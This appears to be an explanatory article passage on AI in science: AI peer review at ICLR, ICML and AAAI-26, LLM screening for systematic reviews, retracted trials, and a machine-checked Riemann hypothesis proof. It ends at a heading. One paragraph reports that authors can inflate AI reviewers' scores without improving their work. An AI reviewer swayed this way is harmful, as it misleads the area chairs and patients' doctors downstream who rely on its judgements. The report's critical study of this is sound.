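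The risk to confidentiality depends on where the paper is under review. ICLR had already posted its submissions online without the authors' names, so a reviewer who gave one to a chatbot revealed little, but a manuscript under review at a journal may contain results that nobody outside the research team has seen. ICML's permissive policy required reviewers to use LLM services that do not train on users' data and that limit how long they keep it, but Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that they could not realistically enforce this.

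ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, which applies to its 2027 conference, requires reviewers who use an LLM to submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the model along with the review. The chairs can then compare the reviewer's own opinion with the final text. The policy suggests that reviewers consider simply submitting the original assessment as their review. It also prohibits using AI to write that assessment, but a reviewer who would hide an AI-written review could also have an LLM write convincing rough notes to submit as the original.

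## Official AI reviews: the AAAI-26 pilot

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) commissioned AI reviews for its 2026 conference and labelled them as such, while ICLR and ICML were looking for reviewers who had secretly used LLMs. The AAAI conference received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process. In a pilot in late 2025, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track received one AI review and at least two human ones.

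### How the system reviewed a paper

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. Models tend to review papers badly when simply told to review them, so the team divided the work into stages. Software first converted each PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables, because the model had misread some of them in early tests with the PDF alone. The model then worked from both the PDF and the text.

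It examined the paper five times, with separate instructions each time:

- story: whether the evidence supports the paper's main claim;
- presentation: whether a researcher could follow the text;
- evaluations: whether the experiments and comparisons are adequate;
- correctness: whether the proofs, equations and algorithms are right;
- significance: what the paper adds to earlier work.

The model could run code to check calculations when it assessed evaluations and correctness. It could search the web when it assessed significance, but had instructions to ignore work that had not passed peer review. That rule could make a paper look more original than it is, because most results in the field appear on arXiv months before a conference publishes them.

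The model combined its findings into a draft, checked it for unsupported claims and revised it. A second model flagged reviews with possible problems, such as revealing an author's identity, and people read the flagged reviews. The team checked the 1,356 references in a sample of 100 reviews. All the cited works existed, but one reference named the wrong venue.

The system finished all the reviews in less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, or less than $23,000 in total. OpenAI, a conference sponsor, donated the computing.

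AAAI did not let the AI system score papers or recommend decisions, and the system did not replace any human reviewers. But senior reviewers and area chairs could use the AI review when deciding which papers to reject after the first phase. Authors could reply to their reviews only if their paper passed that phase, so an AI review could contribute to a rejection before the authors could correct its mistakes.

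### What the survey can show

AAAI asked authors, reviewers and area chairs to rate individual reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with a series of statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. It received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. The AI reviews had the better average on six of nine criteria. These were their five largest advantages and their three disadvantages:

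| Criterion | Better reviews | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
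| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 20% did not. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. They also complained that the reviews focused on trivial problems, were too long and still misread some equations and tables.

These ratings are weak evidence that the AI reviews were correct. Participation was voluntary, and the 575 author responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Respondents also knew which reviews were AI-generated. Length may have helped the AI reviews too. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a review's length strongly influences how people evaluate it.

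That second influence makes the comparison unfair to human reviewers. Their reviews came with a rating that could get the paper rejected, while the AI reviews had no rating, so authors had less reason to resent them. This may partly explain why authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and area chairs did. But it can't fully explain the difference, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

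The main difficulty with rating reviews is that people can't mark one down for missing a flaw they haven't noticed themselves. Among reviewers and area chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Both answers depend on what the respondents knew. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. AAAI had no comparison group of papers without AI reviews, so the pilot cannot show whether the reviews changed any decisions.

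### Errors planted in 120 papers

Biswas and colleagues also ran a test with known errors. They took 120 papers from the previous AAAI conference and had an LLM insert 783 errors, each in its own copy of a paper. Another LLM call then judged whether the review of each copy had identified the inserted error. Two people checked 40 of these judgements and agreed with all but one.

The team compared the full system with a single request for a review. It also asked two people whether a sample of 35 inserted errors deserved mention in a review.

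| Type of error | Caught with a single request | Caught by the full system | Sampled errors that both checkers considered valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

Dividing the work into stages clearly helped. But for significance, the model found 53% of the errors in a dedicated check and included only 45% in the final review, so it dropped some correct findings when it combined its notes.

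The overall 64% figure is hard to interpret because more than a third of the sampled errors were too minor or debatable to count. If that proportion holds for all 783 errors, the system could have caught anywhere from about 43% to all of the serious errors. The 76% figure for correctness is probably the most informative, since the checkers accepted nearly all of those errors.

The test did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged everything as an error would have scored well. The original papers were also online, so a system with web search might have found the unaltered text. No human reviewers read the altered papers for comparison. They might have done worse, since nearly all the human reviews in the earlier experiment missed an inserted flaw, though that experiment used a different paper and a different flaw.

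### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

A year earlier, ICLR had tried using AI to give human reviewers feedback on the reviews they wrote. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could point out vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and neither the authors nor the area chairs saw it.

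One reviewer, for example, had asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's language model. After feedback that the paper already had a table of results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The correction spared the authors a question their paper had already answered, but it didn't test whether the numbers in the table were right.

Thakkar and colleagues chose more than 20,000 of the 44,831 reviews at random for the feedback. Some needed none, and for others the feedback failed automatic quality checks, so 18,946 received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of reviews from before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But the team picked these pairs from reviewers who had adopted most of their feedback, so 89% is not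 the success rate for all revisions.

Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer answers. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers for which at least one review was selected for feedback and 30.8% of those with none. The difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the true effect could range from almost none to an increase of about three points.

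The system seldom commented on reviewers' misunderstandings of the paper, so a large effect on decisions would have been surprising. Its designers had told it to do so only when it was certain of the mistake and could quote the relevant passage. Nearly all its comments were requests for reviewers to be more specific. Because this study was randomised, it provides much stronger evidence than the AAAI survey does that AI changed the reviews, but the change was mostly in how clearly reviewers expressed criticisms they already had.

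### The case for AI reviewing

Supporters argue that AI reviews give authors and area chairs useful information that overworked reviewers don't have time to provide. A model can check every equation in 23,000 papers in a day, and professional rivalry doesn't bias its reviews. Biswas and colleagues propose using AI reviews alongside human ones, because each catches things the other misses. For an area chair with two hurried reviews, a third that finds most technical errors could be worth far more than a dollar.

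Liang, Zhang and colleagues found that even a much older model, GPT-4, raised the same points as a human reviewer about as often as a second human reviewer did. For papers submitted to ICLR, the overlap was 39% between GPT-4 and a human reviewer and 35% between two human reviewers.

Some supporters would also use AI scores to decide which papers need attention first. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested a commercial reviewing tool that he runs on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher score about 82% of the time. ICLR had rejected 90% of the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with half of the whole sample. He does not claim that the tool can rank strong papers or replace reviewers. In a smaller comparison, a one-paragraph prompt to the same model did nearly as well as the full tool, so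 conferences may not need an elaborate system to get a rough score.

Agreement with past decisions doesn't establish that those decisions were right. The agreement is also not fully independent, because about a fifth of the ICLR 2026 reviews were apparently AI-generated. The tool's output may have matched ICLR's decisions partly because those reviews influenced them.

A conference can also use AI before reviewing begins. In January 2026 ICML offered authors feedback from a Google tool before the submission deadline. It provided feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour. Authors could correct real errors and dismiss false alarms. Reviewers and area chairs never saw the feedback, so a mistake by the tool could not directly cause a rejection.

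### The case against

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that conferences should not use current AI systems to write reviews. They say that a system must, at minimum, preserve the variety of expert opinion and be hard for authors to manipulate. They conclude that current systems meet neither condition.

To test the first condition, they converted reviews into numerical representations of their content and wording and measured how similar these were. AI reviews of the same paper were 8.7% more similar to one another than human reviews. AI reviews also repeated phrases across papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1%. In the real ICLR 2026 reviews, AI-generated reviews were also more alike than the others, but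 the difference was much smaller.

Two reviews may be similar because both found the same real flaw, so similarity alone is not a fault. Baumann and colleagues also report that AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. Georgantas found a much higher correlation with human ratings, 0.52, but used different AI reviewers. Georgantas also averaged the human ratings for each paper and included extra papers from the top tier, both of which tend to raise a correlation.

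On the second condition, authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without improving their research. In tests on 60 ICLR papers, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, which could matter for a borderline paper. By comparison, AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 scored papers 0.14 points higher than human reviews did, about a third as much. The AAAI system gave no scores, so this would not have applied directly, but authors might still be able to influence what an AI review emphasises.

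AAAI kept its exact instructions to the model secret to make manipulation harder. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish such instructions so that outsiders can look for biases. A conference could partly satisfy both aims by showing the instructions to independent researchers in confidence, but it could not then claim that anyone can check its system.

Human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent, but Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors vary from person to person and partly cancel out when an area chair weighs several reviews, while a model's errors recur in every review it writes. An author who learns to please the model can do so every time. They don't think the promise of better models justifies using flawed ones now, but they would accept AI assistance for tasks such as detecting invented references, where people can easily check the result.

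They want conferences to run controlled trials before AI influences decisions, and they cite the ICLR feedback study as a good example. Two more trials were under way in 2026: the NeurIPS trial of reviewers with and without an LLM, and one at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. EMNLP shows authors the AI reviews only after they reply to the human ones, then asks them how accurate the AI reviews are. This trial cannot affect which papers are accepted, but it still relies on authors to recognise a correct criticism.

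### When reviewers miss the same flaw

An extra reviewer is less likely to catch what the others missed if they all tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a paper contains a serious flaw and each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of missing it. (This is a plausible figure for an AI reviewer, since the AAAI system missed 36% of the planted errors.) If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If all three rely on the same model and always miss the same flaws, the chance is 40%.

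In between, suppose that the reviewers share an outcome half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance that all three miss the flaw is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 6.4%, or about 23%. With *m* as the chance that one reviewer misses the flaw, *s* as the share of cases in which they succeed or fail together and *n* as the number of reviewers, the general formula is

chance that all miss it = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *m*ⁿ.

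| How often reviewers share an outcome | Three reviewers all miss the flaw | Ten reviewers all miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.4% | 0.01% |
| 10% of the time | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| 50% of the time | 23.2% | 20.0% |
| Always | 40% | 40% |

Adding reviewers helps a lot if they are independent, but hardly at all if they often make the same errors. Ten reviewers who share an outcome half the time are three times as likely to miss the flaw as three independent reviewers.

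Human reviewers are not fully independent either. Those trained in the same field may all accept a faulty method because it is standard there. An AI review could then be valuable because it makes different mistakes, and AAAI's combination of two people and one model would benefit from this. But if one of the two people secretly pastes in a review from the same model, the paper effectively has only two readers, though the area chair still sees three reviews. With the same 40% error rate, the chance that everyone misses the flaw rises from 6.4% to 16%.

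Nobody has measured how often real AI reviewers miss the same errors. The correlation of 0.49 between AI scores is not a reliable value for *s*, because reviewers can also give similar scores when a paper really is good or bad. A better test would be to give several models the same papers with planted errors. If two models each miss 40% of the errors, both should miss the same 16% if they are independent and the same 28% if they share an outcome half the time. Including human reviewers would show whether people catch the errors that the models miss.

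### From shared errors to narrower science

The calculation concerns one flaw in one paper, but a widely used model would miss the same kind of flaw in every paper it reviewed. A careless human reviewer at a conference affects perhaps six papers, while a model that consistently overlooked some statistical mistake could let it into thousands. Anyone who later pooled those papers would find that their results agreed.

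*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) made a broader version of this argument before AAAI's pilot. It compares science that depends on AI to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. In a "monoculture of knowing", researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools. In a "monoculture of knowers", the outlook built into those tools replaces many people's different outlooks. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett said that an error in one widely shared system could affect many fields.

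Messeri and Crockett discuss an AI role they call the "Arbiter", which evaluates papers in place of biased and overworked people. They warn that scientists may think such a system has no point of view when it has absorbed one from its training data and developers. Helen Longino had a similar concern about human communities that share an assumption. An AI reviewer can offer an outside view if the community doesn't share the model's assumptions, but that view becomes less independent as more authors use the same model to plan and write their papers.

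Messeri and Crockett supported their argument with research on how people trust machines and misjudge their own understanding, but they did not measure whether AI had made science more uniform. Hao, Xu and colleagues tried to measure this in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026). They analysed 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in six natural sciences, from biology to geology, and used a language model to identify 310,957 that applied AI methods.

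Another model placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers drew random batches of AI papers and of non-AI papers and measured how much of the space each batch spanned. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers building on AI work engage less with each other's findings. Individual scientists still had good reason to use AI, since those who did published three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers toward subjects with abundant data.

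The 4.63% figure compares AI papers, which made up only 0.75% of the total, with other papers. It does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Some of the difference could come from shared vocabulary, because two papers that both describe a neural network may look alike even if one is about proteins and the other about earthquakes. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data predates LLMs, and none of it concerns peer review.

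*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with greater novelty and more citations, especially where researchers adapted AI to their own field. This is compatible with the finding that papers using AI cluster around fewer subjects, since each paper can still combine ideas in a new way. Whether AI reviewers would add to that clustering depends on how they treat unusual work. AAAI's respondents cited judging novelty most often as something the system did badly.

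## AI and systematic reviews of medical evidence

Doctors deciding whether to prescribe an allergy drug for migraine seldom read the trials. They follow guidelines, and guideline committees rely on systematic reviews. Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in such reviews, said in 2025 that 75% of the World Health Organization's new guidelines in the previous five years cited at least one of its reviews. A false result in a review can therefore change how doctors who have never heard of the original trial treat their patients.

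### From thousands of papers to one number

Reviewers first set a question and decide which studies count, such as randomised trials that compare a migraine drug with a placebo and report migraine days per month. They search several databases, which can return tens of thousands of records. Two or three people screen these by title and abstract, then read the papers that might be eligible in full. They extract the numbers from each eligible trial and assess its risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in its design or conduct could distort the result. In medicine the whole process usually takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*.

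Finally, the reviewers pool the results in a meta-analysis. In the simplest method, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise trials count for more:

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights.

Suppose three genuine trials find that a drug prevents 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 migraine days a month, each with a standard error of 0.5 days. The pooled effect is 0.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 1.0, so the drug may do nothing. If the review also includes an invented trial with an effect of 1.0 day and a standard error of 0.4, that trial receives 34% of the weight. The pooled effect rises to 0.6 days, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.1, and the benefit becomes statistically significant.

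The invented result is close enough to the others that the usual tests for disagreement between trials would not flag it. Whoever invented the trial also chose its weight in the combined result, because they could make up any number of patients.

### otto-SR and twelve Cochrane reviews

Cochrane has used machine learning to identify randomised trials since 2016. LLMs can also decide which studies belong in a review. In June 2025 Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues presented otto-SR, a system that does this, in the preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which they later revised. The system used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to screen papers and o3-mini to extract data, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*.

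Cao's team compared the system with graduate-level researchers on two tasks:

| Measure | Test material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies kept (sensitivity) | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible studies rejected (specificity) | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |

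Sensitivity matters most because a study that screeners wrongly discard disappears from the review, while reviewers can still remove a study that was wrongly kept. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about one trial in a review with 30 eligible trials, and the human researchers would miss five or six. The standard used to score screening was imperfect, though, because it treated the original reviews' final decisions as correct. If otto-SR found an eligible study that the original authors had overlooked, it was counted as an error.

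The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and in most of the reviews it wrongly excluded none. Some of the extra studies may have been newer than the original reviews. According to the June 2025 version of the preprint, the original authors had probably missed a median of two studies per review. In the new meta-analyses, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and another lost one.

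Three changes in 12 reviews is a lot, but with so few reviews the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. A result can also gain or lose statistical significance when the estimated effect has hardly changed.

Two human reviewers did some of the most important work by checking every discrepancy, and the three changed results rest on data they had verified. These checks were needed. If otto-SR kept 2.1% of the ineligible records, as in the first test, it would have let through about 3,000 of them, compared with 114 eligible studies. Human screeners would have let through almost as many ineligible records.

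The June 2025 version stated that otto-SR had completed the 12 reviews in two days, the equivalent of about 12 work-years, and called its performance "superhuman". The revised abstract makes neither claim. The comparison with 12 work-years was generous, since that figure covers whole reviews. Justin Clark of Bond University in Australia objected that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review", according to *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, a *Nature* news story. It did not design the review, search for studies or write up the results. (The revised version added risk of bias, where otto-SR's judgements agreed closely with the reference for randomised trials and less closely for studies of diagnostic tests.)

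Searching may be the hardest of these tasks to hand over to AI. A University of Cambridge library guide cites a 2025 review by Clark and colleagues in which generative AI tools found only 4% to 32% of the relevant studies. Newer models should do better, but they cannot find papers in subscription databases they can't access. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M University library, told The New Republic that AI tools give people a false sense of having searched everything.

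Outside researchers have had little chance to test otto-SR because, according to UBC Wiki, its developers had still not released it publicly in 2026. More broadly, Lai, Sousa-Pinto, Cao and colleagues found in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that studies of LLMs in this field rarely describe verifiable safeguards.

### Cochrane's conditions for using AI

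In autumn 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish evidence syntheses, issued a joint position statement on AI (Flemyng et al., 2025). Under the statement, authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review, but they must oversee it and remain responsible for the whole review. They must also report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible. They should give the tool's version, the evidence that it works for this kind of review, and any financial interest they have in it.

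The statement suggests using AI as a second screener. In rapid reviews, one person often screens abstracts alone and wrongly excludes an estimated 13% of relevant studies. If an AI screener missed 3.3% of relevant studies, as otto-SR did, and its mistakes were unrelated to the person's, both would miss only 0.4% of them (0.13 × 0.033). The real figure would be higher, because a badly written abstract can mislead both screeners.

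Farhad Shokraneh, who specialises in systematic reviews at the universities of Oxford and Bristol, complained to The New Republic that the guidance "tells people what to do, without telling them how to do it". More detailed guidance followed in March 2026, with a rating for each combination of task and tool. According to Cochrane's summary, reviewers may, for example, use AI agents to explore a subject but not to conduct the formal search.

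Cochrane is also running its own trial. It chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. The shortlist of nine included otto-SR, according to slides published by the US National Academies. The trial compares the tools with traditional methods in the work of Cochrane's author teams, starting with two teams. Cochrane can drop a tool that performs badly and add others as the trial continues. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) published the protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, in August, and Cochrane expected results late in the year.

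Rupa Sarkar, who became Cochrane's editor-in-chief in March 2026, wrote in the *Nature* column *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* that current tools were "far from ready for mainstream adoption". Each review had so far taken longer than it would by hand, counting the time needed to train the tools and the people using them. This doesn't contradict the two days otto-SR took, because Cao's team ran its own system on questions that others had already defined. Sarkar also worries that private companies developed most of the tools and keep their workings secret, so nobody outside can check whether a tool favours trials that suit one drug company.

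### Retracted trials in 847 reviews

An AI system that screens studies and extracts their data perfectly can still pool data from a trial that never took place. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, measured how retracted trials affect systematic reviews. For this project, VITALITY, they searched the papers that cited 1,330 retracted randomised trials. Reviewers had pooled 312 of these trials in 847 systematic reviews. The team reproduced 3,902 of the affected meta-analyses exactly, then recalculated each without the retracted trials.

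| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses of 10 studies as for those of 20 or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% versus 8.0%), probably because side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them.

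Removing any trial, even an honest one, can change the result of a small meta-analysis, and Xu and colleagues did not remove honest trials for comparison. They did separate trials retracted for data problems from those retracted for other reasons, but the figures for the second group look like a copying error. They are identical to those for benefit outcomes, including all the confidence intervals, although the benefit group is more than three times as large. If the figures are correct, the two groups had similar rates of change, which would suggest that much of the effect has nothing to do with bad data.

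Xu and colleagues also found 218 meta-analyses, in 68 reviews, whose conclusions would largely change if the retracted trials were removed, and 157 guideline documents that used evidence from those reviews. The 218 include meta-analyses that would have no trials left. Since the original sample contained 205 meta-analyses made up entirely of retracted trials, most of the 218 would probably lose all their evidence rather than reverse their conclusion.

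A guideline may cite a review that includes retracted trials without relying on the results they affect. For example, a 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery pooled 19 trials and found nausea 36% more likely with droperidol than with granisetron. Journals have retracted 16 of those trials, and the other three show no clear difference. A 2014 guideline cited the review but did not use that result. But it called the safety of anti-nausea drugs well established, based on "valid meta-analyses", and journals have retracted all eight trials in the review's comparison of dizziness with droperidol and with a placebo.

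Of the 847 reviews, 38% appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials in them, so their authors could have avoided the problem by looking up each trial. The other reviews appeared before any of their trials were retracted, so their authors could not have known. A smaller study of 50 reviews in leading medical journals, described by the French research centre CRESS, found that 74% predated the retractions. Someone has to correct such reviews after publication, and most of those in VITALITY remained uncorrected.

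### Trials that nobody has retracted

Half of the 1,330 trial retractions in VITALITY took more than 21 months, and a quarter took more than seven years. BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions* describes retracted trials as the small, visible part of a much larger problem. Paper mills produced at least 172 of the retracted trials, and many of their other papers are still in the literature.

A standard assessment of bias offers little protection against invented trials because it relies on the paper's own description of the methods. For instance, a reviewer checks whether the doctors could have known which patient would get the placebo, but a competent forger will describe a procedure that prevented this. otto-SR's close agreement with the reference assessments is therefore no evidence that it would recognise an invented trial.

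Reviewers who suspect a trial have to test whether it could have happened as described. They can check whether the researchers registered it before recruiting patients, and whether one hospital could plausibly have treated so many people in the time reported. A missing registration is only weak evidence against a trial. In the VITALITY study, 81% of the retracted trials were unregistered, but so were many honest trials from the same period.

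Some checks need only arithmetic. If 25 patients each report a whole number of migraine days, the total is a whole number and the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04, so a reported mean of 5.37 is impossible. Reviewers can also look for treatment groups that were too different before the trial started, as in the bixonimania preprint, or too similar. If doubts remain, they can ask for each patient's data and leave the trial out of the review if the authors refuse.

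An AI system that already extracts every number from a trial could run such checks on thousands of papers. Sarkar considers fraud detection and the handling of retractions among the best uses of AI in this field. But a misprint can make the reported mean of an honest trial look impossible, so a person should investigate before excluding the trial. A check for impossible means would also miss a forger who simulates 25 patients in software, because the simulated data will produce a possible mean.

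### Do AI tools notice retractions?

AI research tools were bad at identifying retracted papers in 2025, although looking up a retraction should be easier than detecting fraud. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Hammer (2026) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The first two questions asked for an overview of the paper's subject and relevant articles on it, and the rest asked about the paper itself, including whether a journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for research, did not do so for any paper. SciSpace's overviews included eight of the 15 papers without a warning, and Microsoft Copilot's included two.

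Ten of the papers were the most cited retracted articles, so the tools may do worse on obscure ones. But a tool failed a question if it called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction, even though that word would at least have warned a careful reader.

A team led by the information scientist Mike Thelwall asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 retracted or otherwise discredited articles, 30 times each. ChatGPT did not mention the problem in any of its 6,510 reports, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. In a test reproduced in the AI Incident Database, MIT Technology Review asked the AI research tools Elicit and Consensus questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited five of the papers without a warning, and Consensus cited 18.

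Some companies have since changed their tools. Tay reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* having to search very hard to get SciSpace or Elicit to use a retracted article, and suspects that they rank such papers lower. Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant exclude retracted papers. Exclusion seems safer for a meta-analysis, and it doesn't require a language model, because ordinary software can check each paper's DOI against a database of retractions, though it will miss any that the database hasn't recorded.

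### Asking an agent what a field agrees on

Many people would rather ask an AI tool what scientists agree on than read a review. This can work for a heavily studied question. When a writer for The New Republic asked Elicit whether vaccines cause autism, the answer was that studies had consistently found no association, and it stayed the same however the writer phrased the question.

Less familiar claims are harder for AI systems to verify. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 718 claims from molecular biology, nuclear physics and astronomy. One example is the claim that a particular object is a planet orbiting a particular star. They took the correct answers from databases where experts record which claims have held up. None of the claims came from clinical medicine.

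On 406 of the biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts 60% of the time when it read one abstract the experts had relied on. With five abstracts from a simple search, agreement fell to 52%. The model often rejected a claim because it found no clear support, but failing to find support in a short search is poor evidence against a claim.

The team's own agent, ProClaim, searches in several rounds. It saves each relevant finding to a file, labeled with its source and whether it supports or contradicts the claim, and uses the file to plan the next search. A small separate model scores whether the evidence is sufficient, and the agent stops once the score is high enough or after four rounds. ProClaim agreed with the experts on 73% of all the claims, compared with 68% for the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex running on the same model.

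ProClaim gave no verdict on some of the remaining claims. When it gave one, it was right 77% to 91% of the time, depending on the database. The claims were also harder than most, because the team had filtered three of the five databases to remove claims that a model could answer from memory. Newer models would probably do better, but even a perfect score would mean only that the agent reports expert opinion correctly. The file records what papers report, so the agent would count four papers from one paper mill as four pieces of evidence.

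### Faster reviews and fabricated trials

AI's clearest benefit is that reviewers could update systematic reviews far more often. If they update a review every five years, the average delay before they include a new trial is two and a half years. Monthly updates would cut that to about two weeks, and patients would benefit sooner from a treatment that works.

With more frequent updates, a fabricated trial would also enter a review sooner, but it would be removed sooner. Suppose a journal retracts the trial after 21 months, about the median in VITALITY, and the reviewers remove retracted trials at every update. A review updated monthly would contain the trial for about 21 months. A review updated every 60 months would have only a 35% chance (21/60) of including it before the retraction, but if it did, the trial would stay for 60 months, so the expected time is again 21 months. Updating more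 often therefore doesn't increase the average time a fabricated trial spends in a review, and only faster detection reduces it.

This assumes somebody checks for retractions at every update, but many review authors in VITALITY evidently never checked. It also covers only one trial in one review. If AI makes it easier to invent trials and to write reviews, more fabricated trials will end up in more reviews, even if each trial stays in a review no longer than before.

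Sam Reynolds and three colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed in *Nature* in 2025 that institutions maintain continually updated databases of evidence, which AI could help build and many reviews could share. Sarkar has a similar idea. For example, people reviewing malaria treatments for children and for adults now screen the literature separately, but both could use one collection that AI had assembled and people had verified. Removing a retracted trial from the collection would correct every review based on it. But a fabricated trial that went undetected would also affect all those reviews, so a shared database would need stricter checks than reviewers now apply to a single review.

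## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis: a claim checked by machine

Anyone who pools medical trials has to trust that the trials took place, but a reader with enough time and skill can check every step of a mathematical proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had produced it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was too long for anyone to read, but within a day mathematicians had used proof-checking software to confirm that it was correct.

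### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number x, about one number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version of the hypothesis. If each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, the expected number of primes up to n would be the sum of these probabilities. According to the hypothesis, the actual number differs from this sum by little more than √n. Up to a million, for example, the probabilities add up to about 78,627, and there are 78,498 primes. The difference is about 129, well below √1,000,000, which is 1,000.

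Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but that didn't rule out an exception further on.

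Thousands of published theorems assume the hypothesis. Mathematicians stated this assumption openly, with words such as "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", so the hypothesis was not yet settled.

### How Lean checks a proof

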